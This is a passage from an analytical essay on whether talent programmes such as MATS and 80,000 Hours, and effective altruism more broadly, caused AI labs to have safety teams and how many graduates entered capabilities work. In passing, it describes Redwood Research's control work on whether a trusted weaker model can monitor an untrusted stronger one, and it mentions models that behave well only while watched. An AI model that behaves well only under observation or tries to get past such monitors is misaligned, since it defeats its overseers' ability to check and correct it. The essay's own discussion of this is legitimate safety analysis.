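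Headhunting records come closest to direct evidence about individual posts, but the 15 recent cases that 80,000 Hours describes do not show whether the employers would have found somebody else. De Santis writes in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that roughly half the people who eventually get the jobs in the charity's searches were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. That makes it less likely that all 15 jobs would have stayed empty without the charity, although some might have. The charity's headhunters have helped make more than 40 placements since 2025 and ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one recent quarter, so employers evidently find their lists of candidates useful.

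A hiring manager could answer this question for a particular job in a minute or two. Just after making an offer, the manager would record who the other finalists were and what the lab would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. None of the 17 audited programmes has published anything like this.

### The value of screening

A selective fellowship can help a lab even if it brings in no new applicants. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a safety job and a lab needs 20 minutes to read each application. Reading them all would take 667 hours, or about four months of one person's working time. If a fellowship has already selected 120 of these people, the lab can read only their applications, which would take 40 hours.

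Fellowships also let labs see how someone works over a long period, which labs seem to value more than the time saved. The employers in MATS's later interviews put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from a colleague they trusted, than on credentials, interviews or publications. One said that every professor calls their students brilliant. Farquhar and Shah say it can be especially hard to tell from a CV whether an applicant takes extreme risks from AI seriously, and a summer spent on safety research is fairly good evidence that they do.

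Some employers suggested turning the fellowship into a four-week hiring test, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others wanted longer trials, because a three-month project often fails to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well under close supervision. Both groups wanted better information about candidates, which can help a lab choose better without increasing the number of jobs.

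Screening is becoming more necessary, and parts of it are getting faster. 80,000 Hours reports that employers received more weak candidates through its job board in 2025 than in 2024. Its headhunters used to spend two to five hours on each search, and an AI system has cut that to as little as five minutes in some cases. The charity has since moved effort back towards searches in which people use AI tools, because it values a few excellent searches for top organisations more than many good ones. Software can shorten a list of candidates, but it is a poor substitute for the opinion of a colleague who has worked with a candidate for three months.

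Labs' reliance on fellowships can also make the fellowships look more effective than they are. If labs come to expect a fellowship on a junior applicant's CV, people they would once have hired directly will do one first. The share of safety staff who came through MATS would then rise, even if the labs hired the same people a few months later than before. Good candidates who cannot move to Berkeley or London for a summer may not be hired at all.

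### The labs' own fellowships

Two of the three labs now run safety fellowships. Anthropic announced its programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows now work for four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, with about $15,000 a month for computing. They do not need a doctorate or previous experience in machine learning. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at the company.

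OpenAI started later, with a pilot for outside researchers announced in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026). The pilot offers a stipend, computing support and mentors from the lab, but no access to its internal systems. Google DeepMind appears to have no equivalent. Its *Student Researcher Program* is open to university students in any area of AI and may place them on a team that doesn't work on safety.

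| Programme | Length | Participants | Share hired by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | More than 200 since early 2025 | Over 35% of past cohorts |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 to February 2027 | Not published | First cohort still under way |
| Google Student Researcher Program | 12 to 24 weeks | Not published | Not published |

If all 200 of Anthropic's fellows had finished, a 35% hiring rate would mean 70 hires, or 35 if only half had finished. Either number is large compared with Olson's tally of roughly 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

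The hiring rate is also the best available clue to whether the number of posts at Anthropic is fixed. Anthropic said in an earlier advertisement that it had hired over 40% of the first cohort. If it had offered the same few posts each time, the rate should have fallen sharply as the programme grew, but it fell only slightly. Anthropic either made room for many more researchers or hired fellows instead of other applicants. The first explanation is plausible for a company that has grown past 5,000 employees, but only a full list of its safety hires, including those who weren't fellows, could show how much of each happened.

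Anthropic's programme is a plausible substitute for MATS, because it offers similar work and leads directly to a job. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate that the programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people. If MATS closed, Anthropic could probably fill another 30 places from the applicants it now rejects, though it might have to lower its standard slightly. Some of those applicants may be strong because they trained elsewhere first.

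The labs' own programmes also share staff and premises with the outside ones. Constellation, a Berkeley organisation with its own fellowship for people moving into AI safety, handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the workspace for Anthropic's fellows in Berkeley. OpenAI's fellows can work in the same building. It is therefore hard to treat the labs' programmes as evidence of what would exist without the outside ones. Measuring the overlap would require knowing how many of Anthropic's fellows had already done MATS or a similar programme. Clay's dataset does not show this, because Anthropic's fellowship is not among the nine it covers.

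MATS began in late 2021, whereas Anthropic's first fellows started in early 2025 and OpenAI's in September 2026. Someone whom a lab hired through MATS in 2023 could not have taken the lab's own fellowship instead, though they might have applied for a job directly. Later comparisons may be less clear because Anthropic's programme has broadened. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems for the January 2027 intake, alongside safety and security.

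### Lab staff as teachers

MATS relies on the teams that hire its graduates for mentors. The eleven Anthropic mentors share a single application process and begin the programme by pitching projects. Fellows have about a week to try out ideas before they state their preferences, and mentors often continue to supervise them after the programme. MATS says that fellows in this group often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

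Google DeepMind's staff do much of the same work. In the year to February 2025, about ten members of its safety team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced roughly 25 papers. When a colleague wanted to work on something important that did not need the lab's models or computing power, Shah was more likely to suggest doing it with outside collaborators or as a MATS mentor. Farquhar and Shah call this supervision an investment in the whole field, and say some of the researchers now work at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

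MATS finds applicants, houses and pays them, and matches them with mentors, which the labs would otherwise have to do, but it cannot take credit for everything a fellow learns from a lab mentor. Without MATS, some mentors would presumably have taken on students through their lab's own scheme or privately, and others would have spent the time on their own research.

Mentoring also takes time from senior researchers, who employers say are in short supply, and leaves them less time for junior colleagues at the lab. It is worthwhile for the lab if the fellow soon needs little supervision, or if the project leads to a much better hire. A lab that trains people who then join its competitors gives up that time without benefiting, although that may not trouble a mentor who cares about the field as a whole.

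### AI agents and the next junior researcher

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, now do some of the work that labs used to give to junior researchers. In the interviews of late 2025, some lab teams told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Hiring seems to have begun to adjust already. Farquhar and Shah wrote in their July 2026 notice that applicants may use coding agents in every engineering interview, and that the team expects most applicants who refuse to use them will fail.

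The same agents help experienced people more than beginners. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-generated code, while junior engineers often accept it and leave code that somebody has to rewrite. If that is also true of experiments, a junior researcher who trusts a faulty result could lose a team more time than an agent saves.

Because supervision is scarce, the value of another junior researcher depends on how much senior time each project takes. Suppose a senior researcher must spend two hours a week checking a project that AI agents carry out. A junior researcher who needs three hours of guidance a week to complete one project takes more senior time than the agents do. One who can direct and check agents on three projects with the same guidance takes only one hour per project. Now only the second is clearly a useful hire, though the first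 would have been useful when teams had backlogs of experiments and no agents to run them.

Talent programmes can respond by training people to judge research and direct agents, or by recruiting people who already have experience. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expect people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. MATS has started a residency for up to 30 researchers a year. Larkin reports that it pays $155,000 to $285,000 to pursue an independent research agenda for six to 24 months. Żurek thinks new programmes would be worthwhile if they targeted more senior people or skills that employers still cannot find.

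The harm from hiring fewer juniors comes later, because today's senior researchers were once beginners who needed supervision. A lab that stops training beginners may have too few supervisors in five years. For anyone who shares Kidd's view that artificial general intelligence is a few years away, both that shortage and much of the long-term benefit of training a beginner now matter little.

AI agents affect the value of future hires far more than the credit programmes deserve for past ones. When a MATS fellow joined a lab in 2023, few people had experience of AI safety research and software could do much less of the work. The runner-up for that job may have been much weaker than the runner-up for a similar job in late 2026, after a year in which 2,000 or more people finished fellowships. To estimate displacement across a whole safety team, a researcher would have to ask who else the lab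 could have hired in the year each person joined.

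## Whether the safety teams would have existed at all

Asking who else a lab could have hired assumes that the lab had a safety post to fill. The boldest claim made for effective altruism is that the labs decided to do safety work because of it. Dates alone rule out some versions of that claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
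| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours begins |
| About 2013 | DeepMind makes its first safety hire |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| 2016 | 80,000 Hours makes AI risk its top problem; Dario Amodei joins OpenAI |
| March 2017 | Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI |
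| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic; MATS begins late in the year |

All three teams existed before MATS's first cohort, so MATS cannot have created them, though it may have made them larger. 80,000 Hours was founded a year after DeepMind, but it could have reached people who built the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Singularity Institute is older than all of these organisations and was not part of effective altruism. An online community worried about AI had formed around Yudkowsky's writing years before anyone used the term "effective altruism".

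### A founder's worry at DeepMind

DeepMind's safety work began with Legg. He told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. He has led DeepMind's technical safety team since the company began, and he used to raise the risks of AI with job applicants to see how they reacted.

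Legg can't have got the idea from effective altruism, which in 2010 was a year old and mostly concerned with global poverty. But he had ties to the older online community. His thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

That community also helped DeepMind find money. According to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Yudkowsky introduced them there to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed the company. LessWrong's *Book review* of the same book adds that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was so contrarian, and that by late 2012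 he thought DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who became a major funder of work on existential risk, invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. This money funded an AI company with a founder who worried about AI's dangers, but none of the investors seems to have paid specifically for a safety team.

DeepMind's safety team was tiny for years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, co-founder Shane Legg said that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group", but that he made his first hire in about 2013. That person had already published on the subject but would only agree to work on it part-time, because he feared that dropping capabilities work would hurt his career. When DeepMind recruited Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega to the group in late 2016, Business Insider could not establish when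 it had formed. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and Leike had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. So Legg's conviction was enough to start the work, but at least two of the three people who turned it into a proper team came from organisations close to effective altruism.

### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

OpenAI's founders were also worried about AI risk before they had staff to work on it. Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk had recommended the same book and had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Neither man came from the effective altruism movement. They also had a competitive motive, since Musk in particular did not want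 Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to control the technology alone.

The people who then did the safety work had closer ties to the movement. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both at Google Brain, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Paul Christiano and three others. The paper set out five practical research problems, such as how to stop a system from finding a loophole in its objective or causing damage that its objective does not mention. Amodei moved to OpenAI that year and led its safety research. Christiano, who had been writing about AI risk in the online community for years, followed him there.

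Open Philanthropy (2017) afterwards gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. The money was for general support, and OpenAI's main activity was advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

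According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked it about money for safety research, and it replied with the larger proposal. Amodei and Christiano were already OpenAI researchers. The grant therefore cannot have started OpenAI's safety work, though it may have protected or enlarged it. The money is also hard to separate from friendship, since both men advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

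People still argue about what the $30 million changed. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, gives effectively no weight to the possibility that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He thinks OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money before 2019 and set up its for-profit arm sooner, or its other donors would have given more. Critics answer that frontier research is a gamble and an extra $30 million pays for more attempts, so without it OpenAI might have abandoned the line of work that later attracted Microsoft's first billion. Moskovitz replies that OpenAI only needed results good enough to raise another $30 million, which is much easier. He is defending his own decision, but he is probably right that OpenAI would have started without the grant, because it was already more than a year old and its backers had publicly pledged up to $1 billion. Still, Open Philanthropy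 supplied more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI actually received, which OpenAI has since put at a little over $130 million.

The effect on safety is harder to assess. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room on the board for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them, but that legal limits may prevent anyone from saying more. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but does not appear to have published an answer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. She voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat within days, when he returned.

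### How interpretability reached Anthropic

Interpretability at Anthropic goes back to Google Brain, an ordinary corporate research group with no founding link to effective altruism. Olah worked there on pictures that show what an artificial neuron responds to. He moved to OpenAI in 2018, where his team traced how neurons combine, such as how wheel and window detectors in an image model feed into a car detector. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic and began applying the approach to language models. Nanda learned it from him at Anthropic and later led similar research at Google DeepMind.

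Talent programmes had little to do with the start of interpretability research. Chris Olah had been working on it for several years before MATS existed, and academic groups were studying the insides of neural networks at the same time. 80,000 Hours may have helped bring the method to Google DeepMind through its call with Neel Nanda, and many of the people who took it up later came through talent programmes.

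Anthropic itself owes more to the movement's money than the other labs do. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, taking much of the safety team with them. Tallinn led their first funding round of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 they raised about $500 million more from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors and later imprisoned for fraud. Google and Amazon invested far more from 2023, when Anthropic already had a model to show them.

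Some of the first members of Anthropic's safety team were already doing safety research at OpenAI and would presumably have carried on there for a time, even if unhappily, so not all of the team is a net gain from the early investors' money. That money did make possible a company where those researchers were in charge and where the safety staff could grow with the business.

### Ideas, money and recruitment

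These histories contain three kinds of influence that people often run together when they credit "the movement".

| Lab | Ideas | Money and personal ties | Recruitment programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Kurzweil's book and the online AI-risk community | Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel | None when the work began |
| OpenAI | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as well as rivalry with Google | Open Philanthropy's grant, after the work began; Amodei's and Christiano's ties to Karnofsky | No sign that one created the team |
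| Anthropic | The founders' own safety research at OpenAI | Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX | 80,000 Hours had advised some early staff, such as Nanda; MATS came too late |

Ideas have the strongest claim to credit for the teams' existence, since the founders of all three companies were worried about the dangers of AI before they hired anyone to work on them. Those ideas came mostly from Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Effective altruism spread them widely, and Bostrom's institute was close to the movement in Oxford, but someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 was not necessarily encountering effective altruism. How much credit the movement deserves depends on whether one counts the older community around these writers as part of it. The two are easily confused because many people belonged to both.

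Personal ties between the researchers also predate effective altruism. Legg has known Dario Amodei since about 2005. In 2017 they published a joint DeepMind and OpenAI paper with Christiano and Leike, an early demonstration of how to train AI from human feedback. A handful of researchers who knew each other developed a good part of the early safety agenda at both labs.

Recruitment programmes have the weakest claim to having founded the safety teams, but a better claim to having staffed them. OpenAI already had a safety team when Amodei went on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2017 to talk about the lab and how people could help with its safety work, so the programme was helping an existing team find people. That help might have mattered to people like Legg's part-time recruit, who in 2013 already believed in the problem but was afraid that working on it would ruin his career. Open Philanthropy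 said that one reason for its OpenAI grant was to improve career options for such people. Fellowships, grants and visible colleagues made safety a respectable job, and without some change of that kind a lab could hardly have found ten safety researchers.

### The case that the teams would have come anyway

Companies need models that follow instructions. A language model that has only been pretrained continues a text in a likely way, so it may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A method that improves answers more than a hundredfold increase in size is worth paying for, whatever a company thinks about human extinction. Christiano and Leike helped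 develop it, but academics had been training software agents with human feedback since the 2000s, and some company would surely have tried it on a chatbot before long.

Companies also need models that do not embarrass them. Shah told Wiblin that before every launch Google DeepMind tests whether the model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and that the company will hold the model back if the results are bad enough. This kind of safety is one of perhaps a hundred requirements for Gemini, alongside speed and the ability to speak many languages. Any large company with a public chatbot would need staff to work on it. In 2023 Legg told TIME that there was nothing special about how Google DeepMind was making Gemini behave, since it used much the same techniques as other developers.

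Academic research would have supplied some of the rest. In 2013 a group of mostly Google researchers showed that changes too small to see could make a neural network mislabel an image. A large literature on robustness followed, with little help from people worried about superintelligence. A few years later, the US military's research agency began funding work on explaining AI decisions. Labs could have hired from both fields.

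Regulation would also have pushed the labs towards having safety teams, but later. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when all three labs already had safety researchers, so the law cannot explain why they started. The Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which they can't do without staff. This pressure is not wholly independent of the AI-risk community, because the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models.

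Finally, seeing what AI could do might have persuaded people. TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had once thought Legg's forecast pretty crazy and abruptly changed their minds in 2023. If a capable chatbot could change their minds, it could presumably also have changed the mind of an AI lab head who had never heard of effective altruism.

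### The case that they would have been later, smaller or different

Most of that pressure came late. If the labs had waited until 2023 to take the loss of control over AI seriously, they would have started about ten years after DeepMind's first safety hire and seven years after Amodei joined OpenAI. The delay could have been shorter or longer. Hinton and Bengio had heard the arguments for years before they accepted them, which may have made them quicker to change their minds. The chatbots that caused the alarm relied on training from human feedback, which the labs' safety researchers had helped to develop, so without those researchers the alarm might have come later.

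Universities were not close to doing this work themselves. In notes apparently from a conversation with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Open Philanthropy (2014) reported that there was little research on AI risks and that Cambridge's new centre for existential risk was still at an early stage. The growth that followed depended heavily on the same network. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used Musk's donation, with some help from Open Philanthropy, to give about $7 million to 37 projects. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put about $5.5 million into a new centre under Russell. Research funded by these grants is therefore not evidence that academics would have done the work anyway.

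Shah's account of DeepMind suggests that commercial pressure would have produced a smaller team. He says the company had a safety team well before he joined, "didn't need to have it", and didn't really need to spend the money. He offers this as proof that the company cares, but it also implies that a company that cared less could have shipped much the same products without the team. Shah runs that team, so he has reason to think well of the decision, but he gains nothing obvious by playing down the commercial need for his own staff.

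Even a founder's concern about safety does not guarantee that a safety team will last. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left.

The most likely difference is in what the teams would study. A company will fix whatever its customers, its lawyers or the newspapers complain about, but nobody complains that a model might behave well only while its developers are watching, at least until one is caught doing so. Shah describes outside help with this kind of problem. He says Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its AI systems, but Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, supplied a better way to think about monitoring. Redwood tests whether a weaker model that developers trust can keep a stronger, untrusted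 model in check, even if the stronger one is trying to cause harm. Shah expects the company to use arguments of this kind, in the medium term, to show that misalignment in Gemini will not lead to disaster. Without Redwood, Google DeepMind would still have had monitors, but might have known less about whether they worked.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

If safety teams exist because of commercial need, developers with few ties to effective altruism should have them too, and to some extent they do.

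| Developer | Ties to EA or the AI-risk community | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Few; its long-time chief AI scientist dismissed the idea of existential risk | Harmful content, child safety, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons; alignment later |
| xAI | Few among staff, but strong through its founder and an outside adviser | Very few people; misuse, honesty and sycophancy |
| Leading Chinese companies | Few | Mostly content that the state prohibits, and resistance to jailbreaks |

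Meta is the best test, because it is rich, has done serious AI research since 2013 and employed Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of AI doom, to lead it. Before Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023, more than 350 people tried to provoke bad behaviour from it. Later that year Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It also broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to product and infrastructure groups. Its framework for severe risks, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not an AI system that escapes its developers' control. By early 2026, however, its superintelligence division had a director of alignment. Meta's record fits the prediction that a company without the movement's influence would eventually work on alignment, about a decade after DeepMind and OpenAI.

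xAI fits neither case neatly. Musk founded it in 2023, having worried about AI in public for nearly ten years, given money to the cause and helped to start OpenAI. He could hardly have had more exposure to the ideas. Yet xAI had only two or three safety staff in Olson's tally. Ideas in a founder's head are evidently not enough. Legg had a co-founder who shared his concern and years in which to build a group, and OpenAI had Amodei and Christiano. xAI took on Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, and its risk framework of 2025 relied on a test of whether models lie under pressure that his centre had helped to create. With hardly any safety staff of its own, the company was borrowing from the network that had supplied staff to its competitors.

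In China the state does much of what the founders did in San Francisco and London. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 risks and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and to make sure that it refuses at least 95% of those it is asked. A company needs staff to meet that standard, so regulation can create safety jobs, but it creates them for the problems the regulator has in mind. Some Chinese developers go further. DeepSeek published tests of its R1 model's resistance to jailbreaks, and in 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory issued a framework that covers loss of control, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose founder had been affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute.

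Research output shows a similar divide. An informal count of citations to a year's interpretability papers put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of other developers. The count relied on a quick search, and the person who made it expected people to dispute the criteria but did not think other reasonable criteria would change the order.

Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies are still a poor guide to what would have happened without the movement, because they can read the safety teams' papers, copy their methods and hire their former staff. If the three labs had never done the work, Meta might have started work on alignment even later than it did, so the comparison may understate the movement's effect.

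Sorting has the opposite effect. A researcher who cares about AI risk and has an offer from Anthropic is unlikely to choose Meta. If Anthropic had not existed, some of these people would have gone to Meta and argued for an alignment team there. The gap between the companies today partly reflects where the same few hundred people chose to work, and to that extent it exaggerates how much safety research the movement added overall.

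The developers also differ in ways unrelated to effective altruism. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to modify, which makes it harder to rely on monitors and filters. Chinese companies have had less access to advanced chips and answer to a different government. xAI is much younger than OpenAI or DeepMind. A developer that publishes little may look worse than it is. With so few companies and so many differences, the comparison can support a judgement about what safety staff tend to study when the movement is absent, but not an estimate of how many there would be.

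### Blame for the labs, credit for the concern

A harsher objection is that the world might have needed fewer safety teams if the same network had not helped to create the labs. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside mainstream opinion, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, but he was right about DeepMind's funding. Anthropic's founders and first investors also came largely from the same circles. Some people in the AI-risk community say, with considerable uncertainty, that they would feel better about a world without any of the three labs.

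Their opponents within the community reply, fairly, that anyone who blames the network for the labs must also credit it with the concern about risk, because both came from the same books, conferences and friendships. Without them there might have been no DeepMind in 2010, but there would also have been no group of people who had spent fifteen years thinking about what could go wrong. On this view, AI would have arrived anyway, perhaps a little later, and people would have been less prepared for it.

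The reply shows that critics must be consistent about what they attribute to the network, but it does not show that the benefits were larger. Without the network, the chances of the labs appearing might have been quite different from the chances of the concern about safety appearing. Legg thinks that DeepMind sped AI up a bit and that much of the progress would have come before long anyway, since rival groups often reach good ideas at about the same time. He points out that his company had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that drew so much investment into the field. As a founder, though, he would naturally prefer to believe that his company did little to hasten a danger he has feared since 2001. He is much less sure what would have happened to safety, and says the counterfactual is hard to know.

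There is a decent argument for treating the labs and safety research differently. Vast sums were waiting for anyone who could make AI more capable, while by Shah's account a company could have done without its safety team, and profitable work is more likely to happen without outside help. The critics' best answer is that hardly anyone in 2010 would fund a company that aimed to build general intelligence, so an introduction to one willing investor may have brought forward a whole industry, whereas fear of AI was bound to spread once the systems became impressive. Both arguments depend on how much later each development would have come without the network, which no one has a good way to measure. If the network brought the labs forward by five years and safety research by ten, it gave researchers more time even though it hastened the danger, but if those figures were reversed, it did harm.

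The objection also applies mainly to people and events that came before the talent programmes. MATS played no part in founding DeepMind or its safety team, and 80,000 Hours did not exist when Hassabis met Thiel. If the programmes sped up AI, they did so later, through the people they helped to join the labs.

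## Graduates who went into capabilities work

If talent programmes have made AI more powerful, they did so mainly through the people they trained, advised or introduced to employers. Published figures for the share of graduates in capabilities work range from 1.4% to roughly 10%. Most of the variation comes from differences in who responded, when they responded, and how capabilities work was defined.

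### How many graduates

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one option for describing a current job was "working/interning on AI capabilities". MATS first reported that 7% had chosen it, which matches five of the 72 respondents, and later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the five had finished the programme too recently to fall within the survey's scope. Another two were within scope but first replied in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Adding those two would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni also replied late and would have to be counted too.

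The correction is fair, but the corrected figure depends on a single person. It also leaves out the 85 or so alumni who did not reply, and those working on capabilities may be reluctant to tell an AI safety programme. If 10% of the alumni who did not reply were in capabilities work, the true share would have been about 6%.

MATS published brief job descriptions from the three alumni within scope. One worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic and another on Anthropic's pretraining team. The third was at an incubator for start-ups in "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people. Only the second job is clearly capabilities work. Some alumni on the labs' safety teams ticked both the alignment and the capabilities boxes, so two people with much the same job could have appeared in different columns.

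Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of graduates from his nine fellowships, or about 30 people, went into capabilities work. He counted everyone at a frontier lab who was not explicitly on a safety team, so he would include a lawyer or security engineer at OpenAI, who does no capabilities work, but miss a researcher who builds models at a small start-up. His figure also covers policy and journalism fellowships, whose graduates are less likely to get jobs in pretraining. If all 30 had come through MATS, they would make up about 14% of its 218 profiles.

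The least flattering figure for MATS comes from a commenter in the 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who wrote that MATS's long-run career data showed "our alumni" in safety and capabilities roles at a ratio of 8 to 1. The commenter was apparently Kidd, MATS's chief executive, judging by the word "our" and the way the comment revises an estimate he published in 2023. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS says, that ratio puts about 10% in capabilities.

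| Figure | Who it covers | Share in capabilities | Safety jobs for each capabilities job |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, as first published | 72 alumni | 7% | about 11 |
| MATS survey, corrected | 72 alumni | 1.4% | 56 |
| MATS survey, with two late replies | 74 alumni | 4.1% | about 19 |
| Clay's estimate | 647 people from nine fellowships | 4.5% | about 18 |
| MATS career data, 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | about 10% | 8 |

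The last column counts independent researchers as having safety jobs. For Clay, it assumes that 80% of fellows were in safety, because he found a share very similar to the one MATS reports.

For MATS, 8 to 1 is probably the best of these figures, because it is the most recent, it comes from following careers over time, and MATS had no reason to make itself look worse. But MATS does not appear to have published the data behind it or explained how it classified mixed jobs. The drop from 56 to 8 could mean that alumni drifted towards capabilities work as the labs grew, or that the survey missed people already doing it.

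The ratio is also hard to reconcile with an earlier forecast. In 2023 Kidd wrote for MATS that the programme seemed "very unlikely" to produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers per cohort. About 157 people came through the first four cohorts. If a tenth of them now work in capabilities, that is about four per cohort.

The outcomes of fellows who stayed on after one later cohort do not change the overall finding much. About five months after the programme, MATS found that 61% of them were working full time on safety and 6% were building skills in industry jobs outside safety. The percentages are consistent with a group of 18, in which 6% would be one person. Most of the group had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had done so by then.

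### Epoch AI and Mechanize

These percentages exclude people who came to capabilities work through a job at an organisation that effective altruists funded. The best-known case is Mechanize, which Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced in April 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data with the aim of automating all work. All three had been at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. Epoch studies trends in AI and gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving.

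Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded by calling Besiroglu a traitor, Fortune reported. Jeroen W, in *Jeroen W's Shortform*, worried that people with ties to effective altruism were again starting a company that would speed up AI, as they had with Anthropic. Others in the movement thought Elmore's attack unreasonable. One of Mechanize's founders argued that the case for slowing AI down rests on questionable assumptions, and objected that effective altruists had come to treat that goal as part of their identity. At least one donor to animal charities has invested in the company and thinks it good or at worst neutral.

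Epoch AI did not set out to move people into safety work, so Mechanize provides little evidence about fellowships or career advice. It does show that a count of fellows can miss important departures. Three people who sell training environments could speed up AI more than 30 who join large teams, if the environments work well and several labs buy them.

Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, a long and mostly hostile response to the founders' reasoning, concludes that the three founders' decision to start Mechanize was "highly overdetermined" by their beliefs, including that artificial general intelligence was fairly far off and that its problems would be easy to handle. If so, they would probably have wanted to start such a company wherever they worked. But their years at Epoch AI made them colleagues and gave them a reputation and a detailed knowledge of what drives progress in AI. Without those,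 they might have founded a weaker company or joined someone else's. One Mechanize investor also recalls that an acquaintance helped persuade the founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for their aims. Through Epoch, the funder's money may have helped Mechanize indirectly, but there is no good evidence that the funder chose to support it.

### The break-even point

Let g be the good that one safety researcher does and h the harm that one capabilities researcher does. A programme that puts S people into safety and C into capabilities does net good if

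S × g > C × h, which is the same as h ÷ g < S ÷ C

At 8 to 1, the programme does more good than harm as long as the harm done by one capabilities researcher is less than eight times the good done by one safety researcher. The last column of the table gives the break-even multiple for each of the other figures, including 56 for MATS's corrected survey and about 18 for Clay's estimate.

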